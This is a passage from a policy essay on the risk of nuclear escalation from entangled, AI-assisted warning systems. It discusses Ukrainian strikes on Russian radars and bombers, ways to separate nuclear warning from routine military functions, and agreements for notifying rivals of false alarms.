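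RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* goes further and suggests that a state that feared for its arsenal could use more nuclear weapons at the outset. Russia has planned for small, measured nuclear strikes in a regional war. But if it thought the United States could destroy its remaining forces after the first such strike, it would have a strong incentive to start with a larger one. By Kroenig and Massa's logic, a larger strike would be even more foolish because it would invite heavier retaliation. The disagreement is partly about what would be rational and partly about how leaders in Moscow would see their choices.

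### Whether entanglement could prevent war

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement might make nuclear war less likely. An enemy who wanted to destroy all of China's nuclear missiles would have to find its many DF-21s and DF-26s too, since some of them may carry nuclear warheads. The extra targets make a disarming strike harder and less tempting.

This is a good argument about missiles, because each extra missile is another target, but it does not apply to warning systems. Giving an existing satellite a conventional role adds no target and gives the enemy a second reason to attack it. If one shared AI model replaces separate programs for nuclear warning and regional defence, the enemy has fewer targets.

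They also argue that attackers may leave dual-use systems alone for fear of escalation. Such restraint is possible only if the attacker knows that a system is dual-use, which is hard to tell from outside when the shared part is software or a data centre. Bahney and Péczeli add that attacks on command systems can look attractive early in a crisis, because attacks in space or through computer networks may be reversible, kill nobody and remain invisible to the public.

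The argument is also in tension with the rest of Kroenig and Massa's case, because attackers have little to fear if no leader would ever escalate. They are aware of this and claim only that the argument would follow if the theory of entanglement were correct. They also suggest that a state gradually losing its nuclear forces might sue for peace. That is possible, but its leaders would have to judge their situation correctly, which they may be unable to do after losing their sensors.

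### The American threat to respond

The United States has tried to use the fear of escalation to protect its command systems. In 2018 it threatened to consider a nuclear response to attacks on them, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out was new. It expanded the "extreme circumstances" that might justify nuclear use to include non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities".

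The Biden administration's 2022 review was less specific. It said nuclear weapons were meant to deter nuclear attacks and "a narrow range" of other strategic attacks with severe consequences, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Acton noted in 2024 that the administration had neither repeated the threat about command systems nor ruled it out.

The threat probably still stands. In March 2026 Colby told senators that the Pentagon did not plan another formal posture review and called the first Trump administration's policy on nuclear use "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. In August Colby and Correll said the policy had not changed. The Arms Control Association takes this to mean that in an emergency the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons first after a non-nuclear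 strategic attack. Neither official appears to have repeated the 2018 wording on warning systems, so it is unclear how much weight the current administration gives it.

Critics on both sides of the debate doubt the threat works. Bahney and Péczeli fear that rivals will dismiss it as bluster because a nuclear response would be so disproportionate. They prefer vaguer wording, in which each country declares its dual-use warning and communication systems an integral part of its nuclear forces and promises to respond to attacks on them accordingly. Kroenig and Massa reason that if China would not go to nuclear war over a lost radar, it has little reason to believe the United States would. They would leave a nuclear response possible but rely mainly on making the systems harder to disable.

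### The wars that Kroenig and Massa cite

Kroenig and Massa argue that nuclear powers have used dual-use weapons for decades without setting off a nuclear war. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons, while American leaders were making nuclear threats. Reconnaissance versions of American strategic bombers also flew over sensitive Soviet sites in the 1950s, and Soviet fighters shot some of them down. Moscow could not have known whether a particular aircraft was carrying a nuclear weapon, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

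India and Pakistan have had similar encounters. India bombed Pakistani forces with its nuclear-capable Mirage 2000s in the Kargil conflict of 1999, and used Mirages again in 2002 and 2019. According to Indian sources, Pakistan also used nuclear-capable aircraft in 2019. These episodes, like those of the Cold War, are evidence that states do not treat every ambiguous aircraft as the start of a nuclear attack. But the fighting was limited, and neither set of cases involved a serious attack on a nuclear power's command or warning systems.

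The 1991 Gulf War involved an attack on command systems, perhaps the most complete in modern warfare. Iraq had chemical weapons and had threatened to use them, but Saddam Hussein did not order their use, even though he risked losing contact with his forces. Kroenig and Massa admit that Iraq is "an imperfect analogue", since it had no nuclear weapons. It also faced nuclear powers that had raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation. The case suggests that fear of retaliation can restrain a leader even under heavy bombing. It is weaker evidence about misinterpretation, because Iraq had no missile-warning system whose failure could look like the start of a nuclear war.

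Bahney and Péczeli accept that dual-use weapons have not led to nuclear escalation. They conclude that the greater danger comes from threats to shared command and warning systems, on which there is very little historical evidence. Kroenig and Massa also acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars

Ukraine has since attacked Russian nuclear warning radars and bombers. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on its infrastructure would disrupt a response by its nuclear forces. Acton thought the attacks on the radars met this condition, but he advised taking the threat "seriously rather than literally".

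On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and damaged at least one of its two radars, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). Four days later a drone flew more than 1,700 kilometres to another station, near Orsk. Satellite images showed signs of fire there but no damage to the radar.

Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked their missiles and drones. This was partly plausible for the Armavir radar, which Acton calculated could detect ballistic missiles over a narrow part of the war zone that included Crimea, where Ukraine was using American ATACMS missiles. But he thought the military benefit of the attack was modest, because the missiles were getting through anyway. The Orsk radar faces the Middle East and western China and could not have helped Russia in Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had chosen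 such a distant target, an official replied that Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine".

The United States privately told Ukraine that it was concerned about the strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations. An American official quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024) said the sites had not supported the war at all, which goes further than Acton's assessment. The official feared that Russia might think it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack.

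In Moscow, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks. The politician Dmitry Rogozin suggested that Washington might have known about them or even directed them. No nuclear escalation followed.

Russia could probably tolerate the damage because its warning system has some redundancy. Acton was more worried that Russia might escalate to stop further attacks if it thought that Ukraine would strike more radars and that the United States was choosing the targets to prepare for a nuclear war. He did not believe that the United States had ordered the attacks, but thought Russian leaders might believe it had.

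### Operation Spiderweb

A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine targeted Russia's bombers at five air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks hidden inside Russia, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* in the newsletter missilematters. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while analysts at Jane's confirmed that at least 22 were destroyed or heavily damaged. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, counts at least seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers among the losses. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year.

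The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider’s Web* reports that some Russian military bloggers called for nuclear retaliation. President Trump said that Russia intended to retaliate, and his envoy Keith Kellogg warned of a greater risk of escalation, according to Global Voices' *How the impact of ‘Operation Spiderweb’ is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025). Russia again did not use nuclear weapons.

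Starchak gives two reasons. Bombers make up only 12–13% of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, so Russia could still retaliate against the United States after losing several of them. Russia had also for years used these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine, which had made them conventional weapons in practice. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig similarly said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that bombers would play "at best a supporting role" in a retaliatory strike.

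Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council a few days after the operation, saw it as further evidence that analysts exaggerate the risk. Ukraine had hit several bomber bases less than a year after Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons, and Russia had not used any. But Massa conceded that a state might well use nuclear weapons to stop attacks that could destroy a large part of its arsenal.

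Ukraine has continued to attack Russian air bases. In August 2026 its forces hit a radar unit at Millerovo airfield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine hits Russian airfields as Magyar identifies overnight strike's main target* (2026). In October its navy said it had destroyed six Su-34M fighter-bombers at Borisoglebsk, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Missile Strike Destroyed 6 Russian Warplanes at Voronezh Airfield* (2026). Neither attack hit a strategic bomber or a missile-warning radar, so they add little evidence about whether a misreading would lead to nuclear use.

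### What can be learned from wars that stayed conventional

Acton worries most about one nuclear-armed state attacking another and damaging command or warning systems. None of the main cases meets all of these conditions.

| Case | State under attack had nuclear weapons | Attacker had nuclear weapons | Attack hit command or warning systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers in the early Cold War | Yes | Yes | No |
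| Gulf War, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes |
| India and Pakistan, 1999–2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian radars, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Russian bombers, 2025 | Yes | No | Hardly |

The third column matters because Ukraine could not have followed its attacks with a nuclear strike. Moscow also knew who had attacked it. National Security Journal suggests that Russian leaders might have reacted very differently to the loss of their bombers if they had suspected an American or NATO attack, perhaps by putting the remaining aircraft in the air with nuclear weapons. However, some Russians suspected that Washington was behind the attack on the radars, and Russia still held back, which supports Kroenig and Massa's argument.

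Even if all five cases were good tests, they would be too few to rule out a serious risk. Suppose each incident has the same independent chance of leading to nuclear use.

| Chance of nuclear use in each incident | Chance that 5 incidents all stay conventional | Chance that 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |

Five incidents without nuclear use are strong evidence against a 50% risk of nuclear war per incident, but weak evidence against a 10% risk. They therefore count strongly against the idea that such attacks lead to nuclear war almost automatically. Someone who started out considering risks of 10% and 0.1% equally likely should end up giving the 0.1% risk a probability of about 63%. If the true risk were 1% per incident, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one nuclear war over twenty incidents.

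The outcome in Ukraine does little to settle the dispute because both sides expected it. Acton said at the time that the attack on Armavir "probably won't induce a nuclear war", according to Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia’s War on Ukraine*, and Kroenig and Massa's argument leads to the same prediction. Acton's concern was that even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war is serious.

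The incidents are also a biased sample, because governments often avoid the targets they consider most dangerous, and their allies may urge them to. Podvig thinks the United States probably hinted to Ukraine at some point to be careful with certain targets. If so, the record contains mostly safer attacks, and it would be a mistake to apply their success rate to the attacks that governments avoided.

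Survivorship bias also affects the historical record. If an earlier crisis had led to all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so historians will always find a record without one. This bias matters much less for limited nuclear use, because people would know if, for example, Russia had fired a single tactical weapon in 2024.

Each incident can also change the risk of the next. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Ukraine might conclude from Russia's restraint that it can safely attack missile bases or submarines too. That conclusion could be wrong, because Russia depends far more on these for retaliation than on its bombers. Starchak also thinks similar operations against submarines in port might follow. If attackers keep moving to more sensitive targets until something goes wrong, all the earlier attacks will have made the practice look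 safe.

Nuclear use is too rare to estimate its likelihood by counting cases, but alerts, dispersals and threats are more common. False alarms in 1980 led American crews to start their bombers' engines, and researchers could look for comparable reactions to attacks on dual-use systems. Unusual movements of Russian mobile missiles after Spiderweb, for example, would be evidence of escalation pressure. The lack of a nuclear strike is weaker evidence of safety. The governments best able to detect such movements seldom publish what they see.

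## Separating nuclear warning from routine functions

A nuclear-armed state can make a misreading less likely without a rival's agreement by giving nuclear and conventional tasks different equipment, software or people, an approach known as functional separation. In 2019 Acton considered unilateral steps the most promising because US relations with Russia and China left little room for joint measures. He suggested command systems that are less likely to be hit in a conventional war or better able to withstand one. He also wanted one senior official, such as the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, to be responsible for the effort.

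### What can be separated

Separating nuclear warning from routine functions at one layer of a system often leaves another layer shared. For example, the American control station sends strategic and theatre warnings over different networks but draws both from the same satellites.

| Layer | What separation prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One attack or breakdown blinding both missions | Shared software on the ground; a rival that cannot tell the sensors apart |
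| Data | Bad or planted examples in one archive affecting both missions | The same gaps, if both archives come from the same few wars |
| Models | One model's error reaching both missions; an update for one user changing the other's results | Similar mistakes by models trained on similar examples |
| Thresholds | Regional tolerance of false alarms affecting national leaders | Every error in the score that both missions use |
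| Computers | A strike on one data centre, or a surge of conventional work, disrupting nuclear warning | Faulty software installed on both sets of machines |
| Networks | Malware spreading from one mission to the other by itself | Staff carrying a corrupted update across |
| Staff | Crews applying regional habits to strategic reports | Two crews believing the same wrong screen |

Separating a layer prevents only the shared faults that layer causes. In the earlier illustration, 5% of each channel's errors had a common cause, and both channels gave a false alarm on the same day about once in 54 years. Suppose that a shared model accounts for two of those five percentage points, shared training data for another two, and a shared network for the fifth. Using separate models would lengthen the average interval between joint false alarms to about 88 years. Separating the training data as well would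 lengthen it to about 250 years, and most of the remaining joint errors would come from the network.

Thresholds are the easiest layer to separate because two users can apply different cut-offs to the same score. Staff are harder to separate because a crew that handled only strategic warnings would see few real missiles and would have to practise on simulations, whereas today's crews get practice from the hundreds of regional launches each month. A separate crew would, however, not pick up the theatre habit of reporting when in doubt.

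### Splitting the communications satellites

The United States has decided to separate an important part of its nuclear command system, the protected communications satellites, from conventional operations. The Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) programme will take over the nuclear mission of the six Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, while several Protected Tactical Satcom programmes will serve conventional forces.

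Reducing the risk of nuclear escalation was a minor reason for separating nuclear warning from routine functions. Air Force Space Command's 2013 white paper, *Resiliency and Disaggregated Space Architectures*, argued mainly that smaller and simpler satellites could be cheaper, easier to update and harder for an enemy to eliminate. It cited a weather satellite programme that failed partly because engineers could not make nine advanced sensors work on one spacecraft. It covered the reduced risk of escalation in a single sentence, which predicts that an enemy would understand missions such as nuclear attack warning to be clearly "off limits".

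The Air Force made the main decisions to separate tactical from strategic satellites between 2017 and 2019. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, concluded that the decisions were driven less by strategy than by bureaucratic interests and changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment. The most vocal supporters of the split also wanted more autonomy for space forces. Military organisations could expect to control the tactical satellites, while the strategic ones would stay under the highest leadership. The U.S. Air Force's *Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS)*, a budget document for 2020, gives the programme's previous name as "Protected SATCOM Services - Aggregated".

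A government that separated systems for reasons that had little to do with nuclear risk could later merge them again to save money, unless someone has the job of defending the separation on the grounds that it reduces the risk of escalation. This is an argument for the senior official Acton proposes.

In July 2025 Boeing won a contract for the nuclear half, with an order for two ESS satellites and an option for two more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* gives the value as $2.8 billion in its text, not the $2.4 billion in its headline. Boeing expects to deliver the first two satellites by 2031, and the Space Force plans to have an initial capability by 2032. Defense Daily quotes an official figure of $12 billion for all the ESS satellites, including later ones that will complete global coverage and improve it in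 the Arctic. In 2026 the Space Force awarded $287 million for mission-planning software, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3*.

The conventional half has had more trouble. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Air Force cancelled a planned contract for its more heavily protected tactical satellites in June 2025, citing cost and speed. Two prototypes should launch in 2027, about a year late, and an improved one in 2030. A cheaper programme, Protected Tactical Satcom-Global, will use mostly commercial designs. The Space Force plans 24 satellites under this programme and hopes to launch the first in 2028. Viasat announced in June that it had won a contract to help build the first group (Holmes, 2026, *Viasat Secures PTS-G U.S. Space Force SSC Swarm 1 Contract*).

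The two missions will therefore probably share satellites until at least 2032, fifteen years after the first decisions to separate them. Sharing could last longer if the tactical satellites are late or offer weaker protection, because conventional commanders would have good reason to keep using the strategic ones. Wilson and Rumbaugh expect the new strategic satellites to be much more separate than the old ones but accept that the new ones may occasionally support non-nuclear forces.

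Programmes with separate satellites can still share computing. *Space Systems Command Official Highlights Project Enigma's Benefits to Strategic SATCOM Advancement* (Bennet, 2026) describes a single cloud platform on which government and industry work on ESS. Nothing public suggests that conventional programmes also use it, but someone counting satellites could easily miss such a connection. Air Force Space Command advised planners to consider ground systems and command networks as well as spacecraft.

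### Why the warning satellites remain shared

In 2013 the Air Force was studying the same split for missile warning. In an Air Force journal, Wegner, Adang and Rhemann proposed putting strategic missile warning and protected communications in a "strategic space" layer, apart from tactical systems. The Pentagon has not done this with its new warning satellites:

- Two satellites in geostationary orbit will warn of ballistic missile attacks on the United States, its deployed forces and its allies.
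- Two in polar orbits will detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles as well as tactical ones.
- At least 300 to 500 in low orbit will track missiles, partly in response to new hypersonic weapons, both strategic and tactical.

The United States has chosen to have more warning satellites rather than separate nuclear warning from other functions. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, called the existing satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017 and said he would not support buying more like them. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes Hyten and also the head of the Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them.

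A larger fleet makes each loss less alarming but does not remove the conventional reason for attacking the satellites. It probably also increases the need for shared software, since people cannot watch hundreds of data streams. Hays and Mineiro point out that operators accustomed to detailed data from a few excellent sensors will have to interpret less detailed data from many. Three agencies share the work, and Hays and Mineiro could not tell from unclassified sources how the new designs would meet the strict standards for nuclear systems. A single nuclear explosion at high altitude could also, within weeks or months, disable most low-orbit satellites that lack special protection.

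Warning satellites are harder to separate by function than communications satellites. An operator can give nuclear and conventional users different communications satellites and block each group from using the other's. But an infrared warning satellite detects every missile plume in view, even if its owner wants it only for nuclear warning. To reserve it for that purpose, the owner would have to withhold its data from commanders whose troops were under missile fire. Few governments would do this consistently, and rivals could not verify that they did.

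### What separation costs

Duplicate satellites are expensive. GAO's figures imply that the programme for the two geostationary warning satellites will cost about $6 billion, and the company building the sensor payload has reported an overrun of about $340 million. The low-orbit satellites are much cheaper individually, but the Pentagon has already committed nearly $11 billion to them, according to GAO (2026). GAO notes that each will need replacing about every five years. To maintain a fleet of 300 to 500, the Pentagon would need to launch 60 to 100 a year. Air Force Space Command warned in 2013 that extra launches and ground equipment might cancel out the savings from simpler satellites. Separate software costs far less, though someone still has to build, test and defend a second version.

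A separate model may also have too little data. To be 95% sure that a model misses no more than one launch in 100, testers need about 300 launches without a miss. Regional and other launches at the 2025 rate would provide these in less than three weeks. If testers could use only long-range missile tests, and there were 20 a year, they would need 15 years. It would therefore be better to let the strategic model learn from a checked copy of the regional archive while preventing regional users from changing the model. Examples planted in the archive could still affect both missions if they get past the check.

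Strict control also slows updates. A strategic model that changes only after a long review may not account for new missiles and decoys. The computers that run it need security patches, which can be urgent, and each patch might change the model's results enough to require another test.

Separation can also reduce redundancy. Suppose that six communications satellites each have an independent 10% chance of failing during a war. Nuclear forces that can use all six have a one-in-a-million chance of losing every link. If three of the satellites are reserved for conventional forces, that chance rises to one in a thousand. It would help to let nuclear forces borrow the conventional satellites in an emergency, but never let conventional forces borrow the nuclear ones. The conventional satellites would then still be part of nuclear command, though only as a reserve.

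Separation would also make it easier for an enemy preparing for nuclear war to identify which satellites to destroy first, but it would not create a new motive, because the enemy would have had the same reason to destroy shared satellites. The disadvantage for conventional forces is more certain. According to a 2021 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by Wilson and Rumbaugh, tactical satellites may become more attractive targets once attacking them carries less risk of nuclear escalation. Separation would thus remove the protection that entanglement is claimed to give dual-use systems. A state worried about nuclear war should probably accept that loss.

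### When a rival cannot see the separation

The same 2021 report warned that an enemy might attack both strategic and tactical satellites because it couldn't tell them apart or didn't believe what their owner said about them. This is a realistic concern for the communications satellites, because ESS will operate in geostationary orbit and Space Systems Command plans to put the first group of the new tactical satellites in geosynchronous orbit, at the same altitude.

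Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance of attacking satellites that serve both conventional forces and nuclear command during a conventional war. If each function then gets its own satellites, the enemy worries less about nuclear escalation, and the chance that it attacks the conventional satellites rises to 40%. If one in ten of these attacks also hits a nuclear satellite by mistake, the chance of damage to nuclear command falls from 20% to 4%. But if the enemy cannot tell the two types apart and always attacks both, that chance rises to 40%. In this example, separation makes nuclear command safer only if fewer than half of the attacks hit the nuclear satellites.

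A mistaken attack on a purely nuclear satellite would also look worse to its owner, because officers could no longer attribute it to the satellite's conventional role. In the earlier crisis example, the estimated chance of a nuclear attack was 4% instead of 27% because a conventional motive was likely. Separating the sensors without telling rivals which ones serve nuclear warning could therefore make some incidents more dangerous.

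Hidden separation works better for software, because an attacker usually designs malware for a particular system. In the hypothetical Pacific war, if officers in North America had used a different model on different computers from the interceptor crews, they could still have seen whether any missile was heading their way, whether or not China knew about the second model. Separate data centres offer similar protection, as long as the attacker targets the one used for conventional operations.

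### Measures short of full separation

A state that cannot afford to duplicate every system could still keep one warning channel free of AI. This channel would take satellite and radar data directly and compare them with known missile signatures, as Cold War software did. It would have to branch off before any AI filter, because a track that the filter discards at the ground station never reaches the displays downstream. Engineers replacing old ground software would have to preserve this branch deliberately, since switching off the old processing is the obvious way to save money.

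Officers would also need a rule for when the two channels disagree. Suppose the AI channel detects 97% of launches, the older channel detects 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about one real launch in eight. If staff can express high confidence in an attack only when both channels report a missile, a false alarm from the AI alone will not be enough, but staff will also lack high confidence in about 13% of real single-missile launches. The rule would matter much less in a large attack, since both channels would almost certainly detect some of the missiles.

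If the two missions start from the same model, the strategic users can freeze a copy and test it against their own standard while the regional version continues to change. The boards that already control changes to the American warning system could oversee this. Freezing protects the strategic copy from later mistakes or tampering, but it also preserves any original flaws. A frozen model can still behave differently if its input changes. For instance, the new infrared satellites will produce data unlike the data an older model was trained on. Strategic users should therefore repeat their tests whenever a sensor changes or the software that supplies the model's input changes.

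Labels are a simple way to show officers how much independent evidence they have. A label could list the sensors, model version and intelligence reports behind an assessment, and whether the result meets the theatre or the strategic standard. It would help officers avoid counting the crisis twice and alert them when two apparently separate reports came from the same model. A label might also have exposed the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship sooner. But officers won't read a long list during a four-minute assessment, so the most useful label might be a single number showing how many independent sources support the warning.

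The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses already requires theatre crews to disable their own distribution systems, if necessary, when a system fault produces false reports, until someone corrects the problem. Crews must also immediately report any loss of capability that lasts or is likely to last more than two minutes, giving its cause and the expected time of repair. The reporting requirement would be essential for a shared AI system, because a report that staff had switched off a faulty model would make the outage much less alarming. Operators should also be able to disconnect the strategic users alone, so that regional commanders keep receiving warnings during a missile attack.

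Once the AI is off, people have to take over. The instruction provides for "voice tell", in which sensor sites read their data aloud to the warning centre in a fixed format if the data lines or the main computers fail. It also sets release rules and time limits for voice reports in case both main processing sites stop working. Hayes adds that fires, floods and power cuts have disabled parts of Strategic Command's headquarters, and considers it unknown how well this backup would work.

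Regular exercises would provide some evidence of whether crews can assess an alarm without the AI. In Blair's timeline, crews have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their initial assessment. If they need ten minutes to make that assessment from raw data, the fallback may still help leaders check an alarm, but it will use up most of the time they have to decide. Exercises should sometimes begin without notice and with the AI giving plausible wrong answers, because the hardest part for a crew is recognizing that the model has failed.

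Fail-safe reviews could test whether any of these protections work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In September 2026 it called for new reviews, covering AI, in every nuclear-armed country. Earlier reviews could be based on the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that all three assumptions may now be false.

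A review of shared warning software would need to begin with a list of every model, data source and computer on which strategic warning depends. Reviewers could then test the list by disconnecting a conventional data centre during an exercise and watching for strategic displays that unexpectedly stop. Theatre tools change so quickly that a list that was correct during a periodic review could be wrong a month later, so someone would have to keep it up to date between reviews and have the power to block any change that created a new shared dependency.

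### Comparing the measures

The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works, because nobody has published tests of these measures against AI failures in nuclear warning. For incidental attacks, the ratings cover both making an attack on nuclear warning less likely and limiting the damage. Separate thresholds, labels and a channel without AI offer the most protection for the money, since they can use existing satellites. Separate satellites are the most expensive measure, and their effectiveness depends most on what a rival knows.

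| Measure | Incidental attack | Cyber spread | Common-cause failure | Threshold conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate satellites | High if the rival can tell them apart; otherwise low or harmful | Low | Some | Low |
| Separate models and training data | Some | Some | Some | High |
| Separate thresholds | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Separate computers and networks | Some | High | Some | Low |
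| Separate staff | Low | Low | Low | Some |
| Independent channel without AI | Some | Some | High | Some |
| Frozen, separately tested models | Low | Some | Some | High |
| Labels showing sources | Low | Low | Some | Some |
| Shutting off a faulty feed | Low | Some | Some | Low |
| Rehearsed manual fallback | Some | Some | Some | Low |
| Fail-safe reviews that examine AI | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows | Depends on what follows |

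## Notifying rivals and agreeing limits

A government can separate nuclear warning from routine functions on its own. But if a false alarm leads it to ready its bombers, a rival that notices will not know why unless told. To address this problem, a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

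The agreement has no expiry date and fits some AI failures well. Altering a warning model would count as interference, and if the model showed missiles that did not exist, the clause on unidentified objects would probably apply. A software fault that left the screen blank fits neither description, but the resulting alert could worry a rival just as much.

The government that would have to admit a mistake also decides whether the event was serious enough to report. Days after the American false alarm of November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger, apparently prompted by press reports rather than an American notice. There appears to be no public record of either side using the clause on interference.

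### The agreements and their record

| Agreement | What it requires | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Notice of unidentified objects or signs of interference | Immediately | Ordinary software faults, unless they produce false objects |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours before | Outages and false alarms |
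| US–Soviet, in force 1990 | Notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year | 14 days before | Unplanned alerts |
| US–Soviet, in force 1990 | An end to dangerous interference with command networks | As soon as the side causing it confirms this | War, spacecraft and distant forces |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Three days before | Cruise missiles |
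| Russia–China, 2009 | Notice of ballistic missile launches | In advance | Outages and false alarms |

The United States and Russia notify each other of launches and exercises through two centres, one in each capital. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created them to reduce the risk of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the centres also exchange service messages about maintenance and occasional messages that no treaty requires. Staff contact each other every two hours to test the line. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have proved their worth but admit that this is hard to measure.

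Soviet negotiators accepted the idea of giving advance notice of missile launches on a Sunday during the Moscow summit, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) uses the same centres and has no expiry date, though either side can leave with a year's notice.

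These arrangements remain in place even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Launch notices fall under the separate 1988 agreement and continue, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (May 2026). But the centres have lost much of their daily work. Under New START the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, about six a day, before Russia suspended its participation.

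In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed on a more ambitious plan, to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data on missile and space launches. It never opened, because of disputes over taxes and legal liability and then worsening relations. The centre did have a promising forerunner, in which the two countries prepared together for a software failure in nuclear warning. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado Springs in case the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, produced false missile warnings.

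A joint centre for AI failures would face greater difficulties. Officers could share the finished tracks of a few missiles without revealing much about the sensors, but explaining why a model had produced a false track might require revealing how the model worked.

China and the United States have no standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches. China gave Washington some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. China has a notification agreement with Russia that runs until 2030, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force*. China and the United States, the two countries in the hypothetical Pacific war, thus have the weakest arrangements, and Pacific Forum sees little prospect of bringing China into arms control.

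### Getting a notice to the right people

Even an accurate notice sent well in advance can fail. Russia's foreign ministry received such a notice before the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, but it did not reach the radar crews.

A notice about an American warning failure might go from a warning centre to the Pentagon's command centre, then to the State Department, the Russian defence ministry and finally the officers watching the radars. If each of these four handovers works 95% of the time, the notice reaches those officers only 81% of the time. The tests run every two hours cover only one handover. If that line failed just after a test and nothing else revealed the fault, it could stay out of service for nearly two hours, about four times the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

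Both governments could test the whole route by sending practice notices to the warning crews and timing their arrival. Such an exercise would probably have exposed the gap in Russia's route before 1995.

Sometimes a state does not notify its rival. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their armies to warn it, and India publicly admitted the mistake only two days later. The countries' launch notification agreement did not apply, because it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. Officers responsible for a faulty warning model would have a similar reason to stay silent and hope that nobody had noticed the fault.

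The receiver may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An automatic duty to accept short technical messages might be more reliable in such a dispute than calls between ministers, which each side can treat as a political favour.

### What an AI incident notice would contain

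No existing agreement specifically requires notice of an AI failure in a warning system. A workable agreement would need a trigger that tired officers could recognise without having to judge the risk of nuclear war. It could, for example, require notice whenever a state raises the readiness of its nuclear forces because of a warning, or a loss of warning, that may be false.

Four of the five American incidents described earlier would have met this test. The exception is the 2010 loss of contact with missiles, when only security guards responded. A rival had little to misinterpret, and notifying it would have revealed a weakness.

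Suspected tampering needs a separate rule. If engineers find that someone has altered a model on a nuclear network, notifying the rival immediately could prompt the intruder to hide the evidence. It might be better to wait until engineers have secured the network, unless nuclear forces have already responded. In its first message, the state could ask the rival for information without accusing it, since investigators might still be unsure who was responsible.

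The warning centre would know about a failure first, but officers there should not have to draft diplomatic messages during an alarm. Governments could agree on a short form in peacetime and authorise the duty officer at the national command centre to release it. Senior officials could take over for later messages. A possible schedule would be:

- Within two minutes, the warning centre reports the failure internally, much as American rules already require.
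- Within ten minutes, the duty officer sends the rival a first notice through the risk reduction centre or an equivalent office.
- Within half an hour, the sender gives an update, even if there is nothing new to report.
- Within a few days, officials explain the cause as far as secrecy allows.

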